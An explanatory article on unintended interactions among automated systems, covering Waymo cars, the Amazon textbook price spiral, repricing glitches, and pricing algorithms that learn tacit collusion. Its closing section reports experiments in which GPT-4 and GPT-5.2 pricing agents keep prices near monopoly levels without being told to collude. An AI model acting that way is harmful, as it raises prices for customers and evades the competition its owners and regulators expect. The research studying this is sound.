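# Unintended interactions among automated systems: cases from pricing, trading, nuclear warning, cyber defence and AI agents

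## What counts as an unintended interaction between automated systems

An automated system is software or machinery that detects a signal and acts on it, by a fixed rule or a learned policy, without a person deciding each action. Examples include thermostats, trading programs, missile-warning computers and AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a trading account. An unintended interaction is an effect that arises because automated systems respond to one another, or to the same signal, in a way their operators did not plan. Known cases range from a nuisance in a parking lot to a crash of the American stock market.

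On 28 July 2024, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, driverless Waymo taxis began honking at one another in the San Francisco parking lot, at Second and Harrison streets, where they wait and recharge between rides. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reports that the noise came at all hours and woke people in the buildings next door. The cause was a safety feature, which heise online describes in *Honking in parking lots at night*. A Waymo car sounds its horn when another vehicle reverses towards it, to prevent collisions at low speed. On a street, the other vehicle usually has a driver who can hear the horn and brake. In a lot full of Waymos, every parking manoeuvre made nearby cars honk, with no driver to warn. Waymo said, as NBC Bay Area reported, that the software in each car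 did not identify the car beside it as another Waymo. In Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, a Waymo director said the company had intended the honking for public roads, not for the lot. Waymo needed several attempts to stop it, and a resident's livestream recorded horns at four in the morning after the first patch had gone out.

An unintended interaction requires at least two automated decision processes, an effect that passes from one to another or reaches both at once, and an outcome that no operator chose. One company can own all the systems, as Waymo owned every car in the lot. Nobody could have found the problem there by examining one car, because a single Waymo tested beside a van with a driver in it would have honked at the right moments and passed. Outcomes that come from the joint behaviour of several systems and do not show up in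 any one of them are called emergent outcomes.

The condition about choice is the hardest to apply. A seller whose software settles on high prices may not have chosen them but may be content to keep them.

### Four mechanisms

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it, through other systems, as its own input. Whether the loop is dangerous depends on its gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip around the loop. If a disturbance starts at size *d* and the gain is *g*, its size after *n* trips is *d* × *g*ⁿ. Fifty trips multiply the disturbance about 117 times if the gain is 1.1, but reduce it to half a percent of its original size if the gain is 0.9. A small difference in two harmless-looking rules can therefore determine whether a disturbance fades or grows out of control. How quickly it grows also depends on how long each trip takes, which may be a day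 or a few milliseconds.

Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller, who study the social risks of algorithms, give an everyday example of a loop with a gain of about 1 in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (2025). One of them recalls a dinner party where the host had learned never to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest had learned never to leave food on it. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained. The helpings did not get bigger, but neither rule would have ended the meal. A microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker has a gain above 1, so the sound builds into a howl.

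Systems can also go wrong together without affecting each other. In a correlated response, many of them take the same action at the same moment because they are built alike or read the same signal. On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes also requests a confirmation check, a precaution kept from the service's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some replies long enough to worsen the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock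 to the outage itself and is not a neutral judge, but its account of the backlog is more credible because it is an admission.

Such a backlog can form when cars that usually need help at different times all need it at once. Suppose that each of a thousand cars needs help one minute in a hundred, each for its own reasons. About ten will need it at any given minute, and seldom more than twenty, so a support desk that can help thirty at once seems more than adequate. If one event makes all thousand need help together, most of them will have to wait. The systems don't need a common owner for this kind of problem to occur either. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' chargers and appliances and each calculate, correctly, that two in the morning is the quietest time to switch them on. If all the companies switch them on then, it will no longer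 be the quietest time.

Conflict between controllers is a third route. Chiodo and Müller give the example of two driverless cars from different makers approaching head-on. One has a rule to veer left and the other to veer right, so they collide. Either rule would have worked if both makers had adopted it. Chiodo and Müller acknowledge that traffic law removes much of this danger, but add that the training data for such cars comes mostly from roads full of human drivers. Acting in the wrong order can do the same damage, for instance when a slow controller carries out an instruction that a faster one has already replaced. In the San Francisco blackout, the robotaxis' correlated response led to an ordering problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To free one car, someone may first have to move another, which is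 difficult for a support system that handles every car as a separate case.

In the remaining mechanism, one system passes a false signal to another as fact. Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly marks a customer's account as stolen. The payment system then cancels her rent payment, and the landlord's billing software charges her for paying late. The filter may have estimated a 70 per cent chance of theft, but the payment system received only the mark. Such handovers tend to lose the uncertainty, and each later system is less able to check the signal than the one before.

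### Complexity and coupling

An effect that travels in one of these ways may still have no significant consequences. The usual vocabulary for explaining why some effects do and others don't comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of the reactor core melted. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

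Perrow explained accidents of this kind by two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Its signs include feedback loops, controls that act on one another, shared components and indirect information about what is happening. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack. A change in one part rapidly alters others, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and the only buffers are those the designers built in.

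Tight coupling and complexity can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, the water escapes too fast to stop, but everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because its many parts affect each other in odd ways but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow held that accidents in such a system are "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run, even if rare. He also thought such a system was hard to run, because tight coupling requires quick decisions by central managers who can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by people close enough to the parts to make sense of small failures. This dilemma is worse when the interacting systems belong to different firms, since there may be no central management.

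Automation tends to make a system more tightly coupled, because a program that acts at once removes the pause in which a person might have noticed something. This makes Perrow's scheme useful for the cases that follow, but it needs two corrections, both made by the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). Perrow's accidents begin with two or more failures, but Dulac and colleagues observe that parts in perfect working order can also interact in unsafe ways. The honking cars are an example, because no horn or sensor in the lot was broken.

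Dulac and colleagues also object that Perrow was too pessimistic. He argued that safety measures add complexity and so cause new accidents, and he had good examples, such as the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and that designers can also simplify and decouple systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. This reply is persuasive for systems whose designer has authority over the whole, but automated systems that interact by chance in a market or on a network have no such designer.

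### Where the class ends

A bug in a single program does not count as an unintended interaction, but the case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is borderline. Chiodo and Müller recount that on 1 August 2012 a technician there forgot to copy new code to a server, so the firm's software did not record completed orders as complete and kept placing them. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller count this as a collision among algorithms inside one firm. It fits better as a bug, because inspecting that one server would have revealed the missing code, whereas nobody could have predicted the honking by inspecting one Waymo.

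Deliberate attacks and the lawful exploitation of someone else's automated rules both fail the condition that no operator chose the outcome. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) mentions the energy company Enron in connection with such exploitation. Some electricity markets set prices by a known optimisation procedure, and a power plant owner who knows the procedure can schedule maintenance to move the price. Enron's case is excluded because the company got the result it wanted. Classification is harder when an attack sets off more than the attacker planned. A forged signal may provoke one firm's program, whose reaction provokes ten others, when the forger wanted only the first reaction. The chain of reactions then counts as an unintended interaction, although the forgery does not.

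Simple human error also doesn't count as an unintended interaction. If a clerk types an extra zero and a machine sells ten times too much, a single automated process has carried out a mistaken order. But investigators blame human error too readily. *Accidents, Normal* notes that the people at the bottom of an organisation are generally the first to be blamed, partly because retraining them costs less than rebuilding the system around them. At Three Mile Island, the operators were blamed for cutting back the emergency cooling water, although they had been trained to do so. A case that involves human error therefore still counts if the automated systems then did something together that the error alone would not have caused.

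Perrow's narrow use of the term "system accident" is a reason not to stretch a category. He excluded the Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez disasters because designers, managers or workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

### Who has grouped these cases

The grouping is fairly recent, and the people who made it were arguing for particular policies. In April 2015 governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Alexander Velez-Green (2015), a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, used the occasion to group a price war between two booksellers' programs with a Soviet nuclear false alarm and the flash crash of 2010. His essay, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, uses these cases to argue that a person should stay in the decision as a "human circuit breaker". His colleague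 Paul Scharre warned the delegates of a "flash war" between weapons that interact at machine speed, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), and cited only the flash crash as a precedent. He made a different proposal, that countries discuss "rules of the road" for building autonomy into weapons, since they are unlikely to share their algorithms.

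Machine learning researchers started with a long list of single systems that had produced absurd results by pursuing a flawed measure of success. Manheim extended the list to several systems at once, and coined the term "accidental steering" for cases in which their combined actions push a shared environment into a state that at least one of them was not built for. This can happen without malice, even when each action would be beneficial alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) then assembled a much larger catalogue for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, because developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will increasingly operate among others.

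Chiodo and Müller use the term "algorithmic collision" only for harmful interactions between algorithms deployed without awareness of each other. They distinguish it from collusion, in which algorithms work together to get round a rule. They are most concerned that nobody, including regulators, has a list of which algorithms are running where. They describe their paper as an early concept paper, and its evidence consists of real and imagined examples. One of the real ones is the booksellers' price war that Velez-Green had opened with ten years earlier, in which two sellers each set their price for a textbook about flies by multiplying the other's price.

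## Two booksellers' pricing rules and the $23.7 million textbook

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 textbook on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Eisen writes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54 and two sellers were offering new ones. The cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91.

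Eisen at first suspected a graduate student with too much free time. But the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, looked like real businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the past year. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from more than $400,000 to under $5,000. By the end of that day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57 and the gap had widened again.

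He kept watching until he could see the pattern. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This continued for another week.

Profnath presumably chose its rule because it had a copy to sell and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that third-party software let Amazon sellers set such rules, such as always staying a dollar below a rival.

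Bordeebook's rule is odder, since a seller who always charges more than its only competitor should sell nothing. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book. It had copied profnath's listing at a higher price and trusted its reputation to bring in an order. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere and send it on, and the 27 per cent markup would compensate it for the effort. Eisen also considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a long record, but he thought this was risky to rely on while a book sat unsold. If his preferred explanation was right, both rules made sense at ordinary prices. With profnath's copy at $40, bordeebook would have asked $50.82. At the peak, the same rule implied buying a textbook for about $18.65 million and reselling it at a profit of about $5 million.

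### The arithmetic of the spiral

Call bordeebook's price at the end of one cycle *B*. In the next cycle profnath sets 0.9983 × *B*, and bordeebook multiplies that by 1.270589. The loop gain is therefore the product of the two multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268429

Bordeebook's price rose by almost 27 per cent a day, so after *n* days it was *B*₀ × 1.268429ⁿ, where *B*₀ is the starting price. When Eisen's colleague first saw the page, *B*₀ was 1.270589 × $1,730,045.91, or about $2,198,177. Two cycles raise it to about $3,536,674, within two dollars of the price Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten cycles multiply *B*₀ by 10.78106, giving about $23,698,690. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the multipliers is enough to explain the difference.

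In their retelling, Chiodo and Müller mistakenly give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963. Eisen's post gives 0.9983, which matches the prices. The wrong multiplier produces a gain of 1.2659 per cycle, and ten cycles at that gain end about $470,000 short of the peak.

The price doubled about every 2.9 days (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268429). Starting at $100 and updating once a day, the same rules would have taken six weeks to reach $2.2 million, the price when somebody happened to look. This gives a rough idea of how long the spiral had gone unnoticed.

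More generally, suppose one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the other always charges *b* times the first's. The gain is *a* × *b*, so both prices climb without limit if that product is above 1 and sink towards zero if it is below. Profnath's discount of 0.17 per cent barely offset bordeebook's markup of 27 per cent. To halt the climb, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21 per cent, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is about 0.787. A fixed discount of, say, a dollar would not have helped either, because the markup would have outweighed it whenever bordeebook's price was above about $4.70. Neither seller could have worked this out from its own rule alone, since the gain depends on both.

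A product below 1 prevents very high prices but makes prices fall instead. If both sellers charged 0.9983 times the other's price, the product would be about 0.9966 and prices would halve every 204 cycles. That would take nearly seven months at one cycle a day, but only about two days at one every 15 minutes. *Why Your Amazon Repricing Keeps Lowering Your Price to the Bottom*, a guide by the software vendor Repricer, describes two programs that take turns cutting a penny until both sellers reach their minimum prices. Some sellers may exploit this behaviour. A reader's comment on the trade site ChannelX (2014) describes a man who phoned a radio programme to explain his method. He lowered his own prices to bring down those of sellers with repricing software, waited for them to sell out, and then raised his prices again. The story is second-hand, but Eisen had expected this kind of mischief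 as soon as he found he could predict a stranger's price to five digits.

A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, much as price limits do on stock exchanges. A $200 ceiling on bordeebook's price would have held profnath's at $199.66, and the same ceiling on profnath's price would have held bordeebook's at $254.12. Prices would still rise to the ceiling and stay there, because a ceiling does not lower the loop gain, and somebody would still have to notice that $200 is too much for the book. But a ceiling protects a seller who doesn't know the other seller's rule.

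A third new copy might have had the same effect. Chiodo and Müller describe both rules as following the cheapest competing offer rather than one particular rival. With only two new copies on sale, the prices would be the same either way. If they are right, a third seller with a fixed price of $100 would have kept profnath's price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $126.84. The fifteen used copies did not hold prices down, so the programs evidently ignored them.

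### What the prices can and cannot prove

Eisen never saw either seller's code and worked out both rules from the prices. A high price alone would have been poor evidence, because some sellers ask absurd sums on purpose. WRAL's *Amazon’s Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback*, a New York Times report from 2018, describes a shop on Amazon asking about $600 for each of the books on its first few pages, including *Fahrenheit 451*. A former Amazon brand specialist said a seller who asks $610 for a $10 book needs only one buyer. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) describes an unexplained case, a book listed at $33,634.25 on Amazon and $17.76 on another site. Some readers blamed two bots marking up each other's listings, while another suspected that a seller had uploaded a spreadsheet with a stock number in the price column.

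Eisen's evidence is much better than that because he had a sequence of prices. The same two ratios recurred daily, one of them exact to six decimal places, and it is hard to imagine anyone entering such figures by hand. It is about as certain as it can be without the code that two automatic rules were responding to each other's prices. The sellers' motives are less certain, since we can't tell from the prices whether bordeebook had a copy in stock.

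How the price rise ended is also less clear than most retellings suggest. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, says it was profnath, and Chiodo and Müller add that the seller who noticed switched its program off while the other left its own running. None of these accounts quotes either seller.

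The old loop did not simply restart after someone stepped in. Anderson found that the price had risen again to $237.19 by 23 April. Four cycles at the old gain would have taken bordeebook's price to about $349, and no whole number of cycles would have produced $237.19, so at least one rule had changed or another price had affected the result. A few days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, although a larger seller had a better one for $197.67.

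The price spiral probably did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy cheaply. The two sellers didn't benefit either, unlike sellers whose pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

### Goods for a penny

Pricing software did far more damage on Friday, 12 December 2014. RepricerExpress, a program from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, adjusts Amazon sellers' prices to keep them competitive. Between seven and eight that evening, it cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that a video games retailer shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Martin Le Corre, who sells toys, found out when a competitor rang him. He told The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*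 that by the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, and Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 worth as dispatched.

Estimates of the total are unreliable. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) puts the number of sellers at around 2,000, but that figure and the 75 million both appear to come from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. Amazon cancelled most of the orders. It declined to compensate sellers for the rest, according to South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch*.

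Most of the evidence points to a fault in one program. The company emailed its clients that same evening that the trouble was "an issue with our software", Channel 4 News reported. In a statement that ChannelX printed in full, the chief executive also blamed a problem with RepricerExpress that sent incorrect prices to Amazon. The incident could easily be mistaken for the bookseller case in reverse, with programs undercutting one another down to a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) did describe a "self-reinforcing loop", but gave no source for it.

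A price war also fits the facts badly. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that the program was never supposed to go below each seller's minimum price, so a price war could have reached a penny only if that safeguard had failed. To bring an item from £100 to 1p within an hour, two programs taking turns to cut a penny would have had to make 9,999 cuts, nearly three a second, and the same would have had to happen to thousands of unrelated products at once. The company was still looking for the cause when it made its statement, so a loop remains possible. The evidence, though, points to a software bug like Knight Capital's missing code, except that this one affected many customers.

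The size of the losses depended on other systems, which processed the false prices as valid. Amazon's site displayed them and its warehouses shipped the goods. Sellers who packed their own orders could notice the error and cancel, but those who kept their stock with Amazon often found out too late. Stephen Palmer, a Scottish shopkeeper, told The Guardian that a customer had ordered 59 mobile phones at a penny each. Amazon's distribution centre marked the order as dispatched 24 hours after he phoned to stop it.

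Amazon had already planned a remedy. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that in the week before the fault, the company had told British sellers of a new policy, due on 14 January 2015. Sellers would no longer be able to opt out of all its checks for pricing errors at once, and would have to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product. If they did not, Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked like a mistake. An advantage of having the limit on Amazon's side, rather than inside the pricing program, is that a fault in the program cannot also disable the limit.

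In April 2018 another repricing service, Informed Repricer, began cutting customers' prices to beat their own offers, but a limit inside the program held. Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018) reproduces the firm's own post-mortem, so this case, unlike the booksellers', has an explanation from people who had read the code. A small change meant to cure database delays left the seller's identity blank when the program checked who held the Buy Box, the offer that Amazon presents as its preferred deal for a product. The program therefore treated its own customer's winning offer as a rival's and kept cutting the price to win a place that the customer already had. Two patches failed before engineers found the cause, four days after the first complaint. About 200 customers had their prices cut to the minimum they had set, but no lower.

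## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but more advanced pricing software adjusts its own rules. It tries different prices, records what each one earned and shifts towards the most profitable. If every seller in a market uses such software, prices may settle and stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers, which economists call tacit collusion.

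*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a system of reward and punishment, not just high prices. A seller that keeps its price high benefits because its rivals do the same, while a seller that cuts its price loses more from their response than it gains from the cut. Without such a system, high prices are a mistake because any seller could earn more by charging less, and a program that kept failing to do so would probably not stay in use for long. High prices backed by punishment can last because a seller would earn less by cutting them.

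### The repeated pricing game

In the standard model of collusion, sellers of similar products set their prices at the same moment, see what everyone charged, and then do it again, indefinitely. Calvano and colleagues' main version has two sellers. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ the first seller sells the quantity

*q*₁ = e^(8 − 4*p*₁) ÷ [e^(8 − 4*p*₁) + e^(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

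The first seller's sales fall when it raises its price and rise when its rival does. The 1 at the end stands for the customers' option of buying nothing. The seller's profit is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.223. This price is above the cost of 1 because the products differ slightly, so a seller who charges a little more than its rival keeps some customers. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price of about 1.92 and earn 0.337 per product.

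Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the first situation to the second:

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. For example, two sellers who each earn 0.32 have a Δ of about 0.85.

### Two programs that learn by trial and error

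The sellers in the experiment were programs that used Q-learning, a simple and popular method of learning from rewards. Such a program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. In this game the situation is the pair of prices from the period before. Each program could choose among 15 prices, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. A cell holds *Q*(*s*, *p*), an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging price *p* in situation *s*. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

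new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [π + δ × best *Q*(*s*′)]

The bracket contains the profit just earned, π, plus δ times the highest estimate in the row for the new situation *s*′, where δ is the weight on future profits. The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts. When α is 0.15, the old estimate keeps 85 per cent of its weight.

The programs sometimes picked a price at random, because a program that always picked the price with the highest estimate might never find a better one. The probability of a random choice after *t* periods was e^(−β*t*), which falls from 1 towards zero. With β at 0.000004, the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the programs chose randomly 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent of the time after a million. The programs had no advance information about demand, could not send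 messages and were not instructed to collude. For each setting, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 markets, each until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

Prices nearly always ended above the competitive level, though rarely as high as the monopoly price. Δ averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. This decline seems slower than among people. A survey of laboratory experiments found tacit collusion common with two human sellers and almost absent with four, although some later experiments were less clear-cut. Giving one seller half the other's costs lowered Δ only to 0.76. Collusion fell most when a seller entered and left the market at random, which brought Δ below 0.6.

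Punishment requires a memory of past prices and some weight on future profits, so Calvano and colleagues tested what happened when each was reduced or removed. When they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain Δ dropped to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. The same learning method therefore kept prices high only where punishment could work.

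### The response to a price cut

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and then let it choose freely again.

Both programs often settled on a price of 1.78. From there, the most profitable one-period cut was to about 1.60, which by the demand formula would raise the seller's profit in that period by about 10 per cent. In the period after such a cut, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The first program, able to choose its own price again, charged only slightly more than that on average. If both charge 1.54, each earns about 22 per cent less than at 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per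 cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further, below the level of the original cut. This makes sense as punishment, whereas a system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not do it. In 92 per cent of the markets, prices eventually returned to their old level whatever pair of prices they started from. Unlike the booksellers' loop, this one is stable, which harms customers because the high price returns after a disturbance.

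Some economists suspect that such results are an artefact of poor exploration. In a 2008 experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning sellers also earned more than competition would allow, but the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory or foresight. Those programs could not punish a rival, so they had probably just failed to learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes renewed the debate in 2021 with programs that, like Calvano's, learned only from the prices they actually charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The retaliation that followed forced price cuts supports this reply, because a program that had merely failed to learn would not be expected to retaliate. But the reply defends only one way of learning,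 and companies seldom disclose how their software learns.

A more serious difficulty is that the programs learn slowly. With middling settings they took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that a company can train its program in a simulation before using it. However, the simulated rival may not resemble the real one. When the researchers paired trained programs that had not met before, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, although not quite to its old level. Each pair of programs seems to work out its own way of colluding, so most of the collusion disappears at first when either program gets a new opponent.

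### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations offer a test outside the laboratory. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which passes the data on to websites and apps. The government wanted to help motorists find cheap petrol, but the data also lets a station's software track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices from 2016 to 2018 to compare the margins of stations that adopted it with those of stations that did not.

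Nobody published a list of adopters, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked at how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was thought to have arrived.

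Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which may subsidise the software for all its stations. That decision should not depend on the manager of any one station. The method would give misleading results if a brand introduced the software together with a new pricing policy.

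On this basis, adoption raised margins by an average of 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 per cent, but stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In places with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents, about 38 per cent, when both did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

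The timing also fits slow learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, each station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, which makes undercutting pointless, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this pattern is built into the method, which uses fast reactions to identify adopters, but that does not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

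Estimates of the rise in margins differ between versions of the study. A working paper by Assad gives 28 per cent for two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. A summary by two of its co-authors, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), reports almost 40 per cent for markets of two or three stations where all adopted. It also describes a stricter test for adoption, based on four measures, which about 20 per cent of stations passed. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave a figure of 30 per cent when advertising a talk by Ershov. The finding that margins rise only when every station adopts has been more consistent than these estimates.

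Even so, higher margins need not come from reward and punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise simply because algorithms react quickly and commit their owners to a response. If a rival's software will match any price cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers. In their model, prices can also rise when only one firm has the better technology, but this did not happen at the German stations. However, they also find that collusive prices can be sustained when all firms have fast algorithms, and the German results can't rule that out.

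It is also unclear how independent the programs were. Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Two competitors with the same supplier might have had separate programs that learned to follow each other, or one shared program that drew on data from both. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands, and want competition authorities to take a census of the software.

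### Sellers built on language models

A Q-learning program learns from scratch, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before a seller first uses it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in Calvano's pricing game because these models seemed likely to avoid two practical objections to the older programs. The older programs take a long time to train, and several researchers have objected that competitors can easily exploit them. Calvano and colleagues found little room for such exploitation once training was complete, but left open what a clever opponent could do before then.

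In the main experiment, two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. In each period, each model received its cost, up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and the notes it had written the period before. Its instructions were to prioritise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine, and the models could communicate only through prices.

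Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated the importance of profit and warned against actions that would undermine it. The second encouraged risky experiments to gain information and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. Under the second, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price, and profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55.

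A seller could easily choose the first version without any thought of collusion. The added sentence changed only the emphasis, since models given the first instructions also answered, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more. It is also hard to guess which wording will help. Economic theory predicts that impatient sellers collude less, so Fish and colleagues tried telling the model that profit now is better than profit later. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685, and price wars came up more often in the model's notes.

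Fish and colleagues used those notes in an experiment that would be impossible with people. They reset past runs to an earlier period, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These effects are small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92, but they show that the notes influenced the price.

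The evidence of punishment is weaker here than for Q-learning. Under the first instructions, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, the seller's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower on average. Under the second, the response was about a fifth of that and barely distinguishable from zero. An average can hide a few sharp reactions, but a response this mild would not deter much undercutting. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, the seller with the second version charged less and earned more than its rival. The high prices may therefore depend more on sellers expecting a price war than on any real danger of one. That would make them less secure than the high prices in Calvano's study, since an owner who noticed could profit from a more aggressive prompt.

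The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. The market was still simple, with a fixed number of periods and the same model on both sides.

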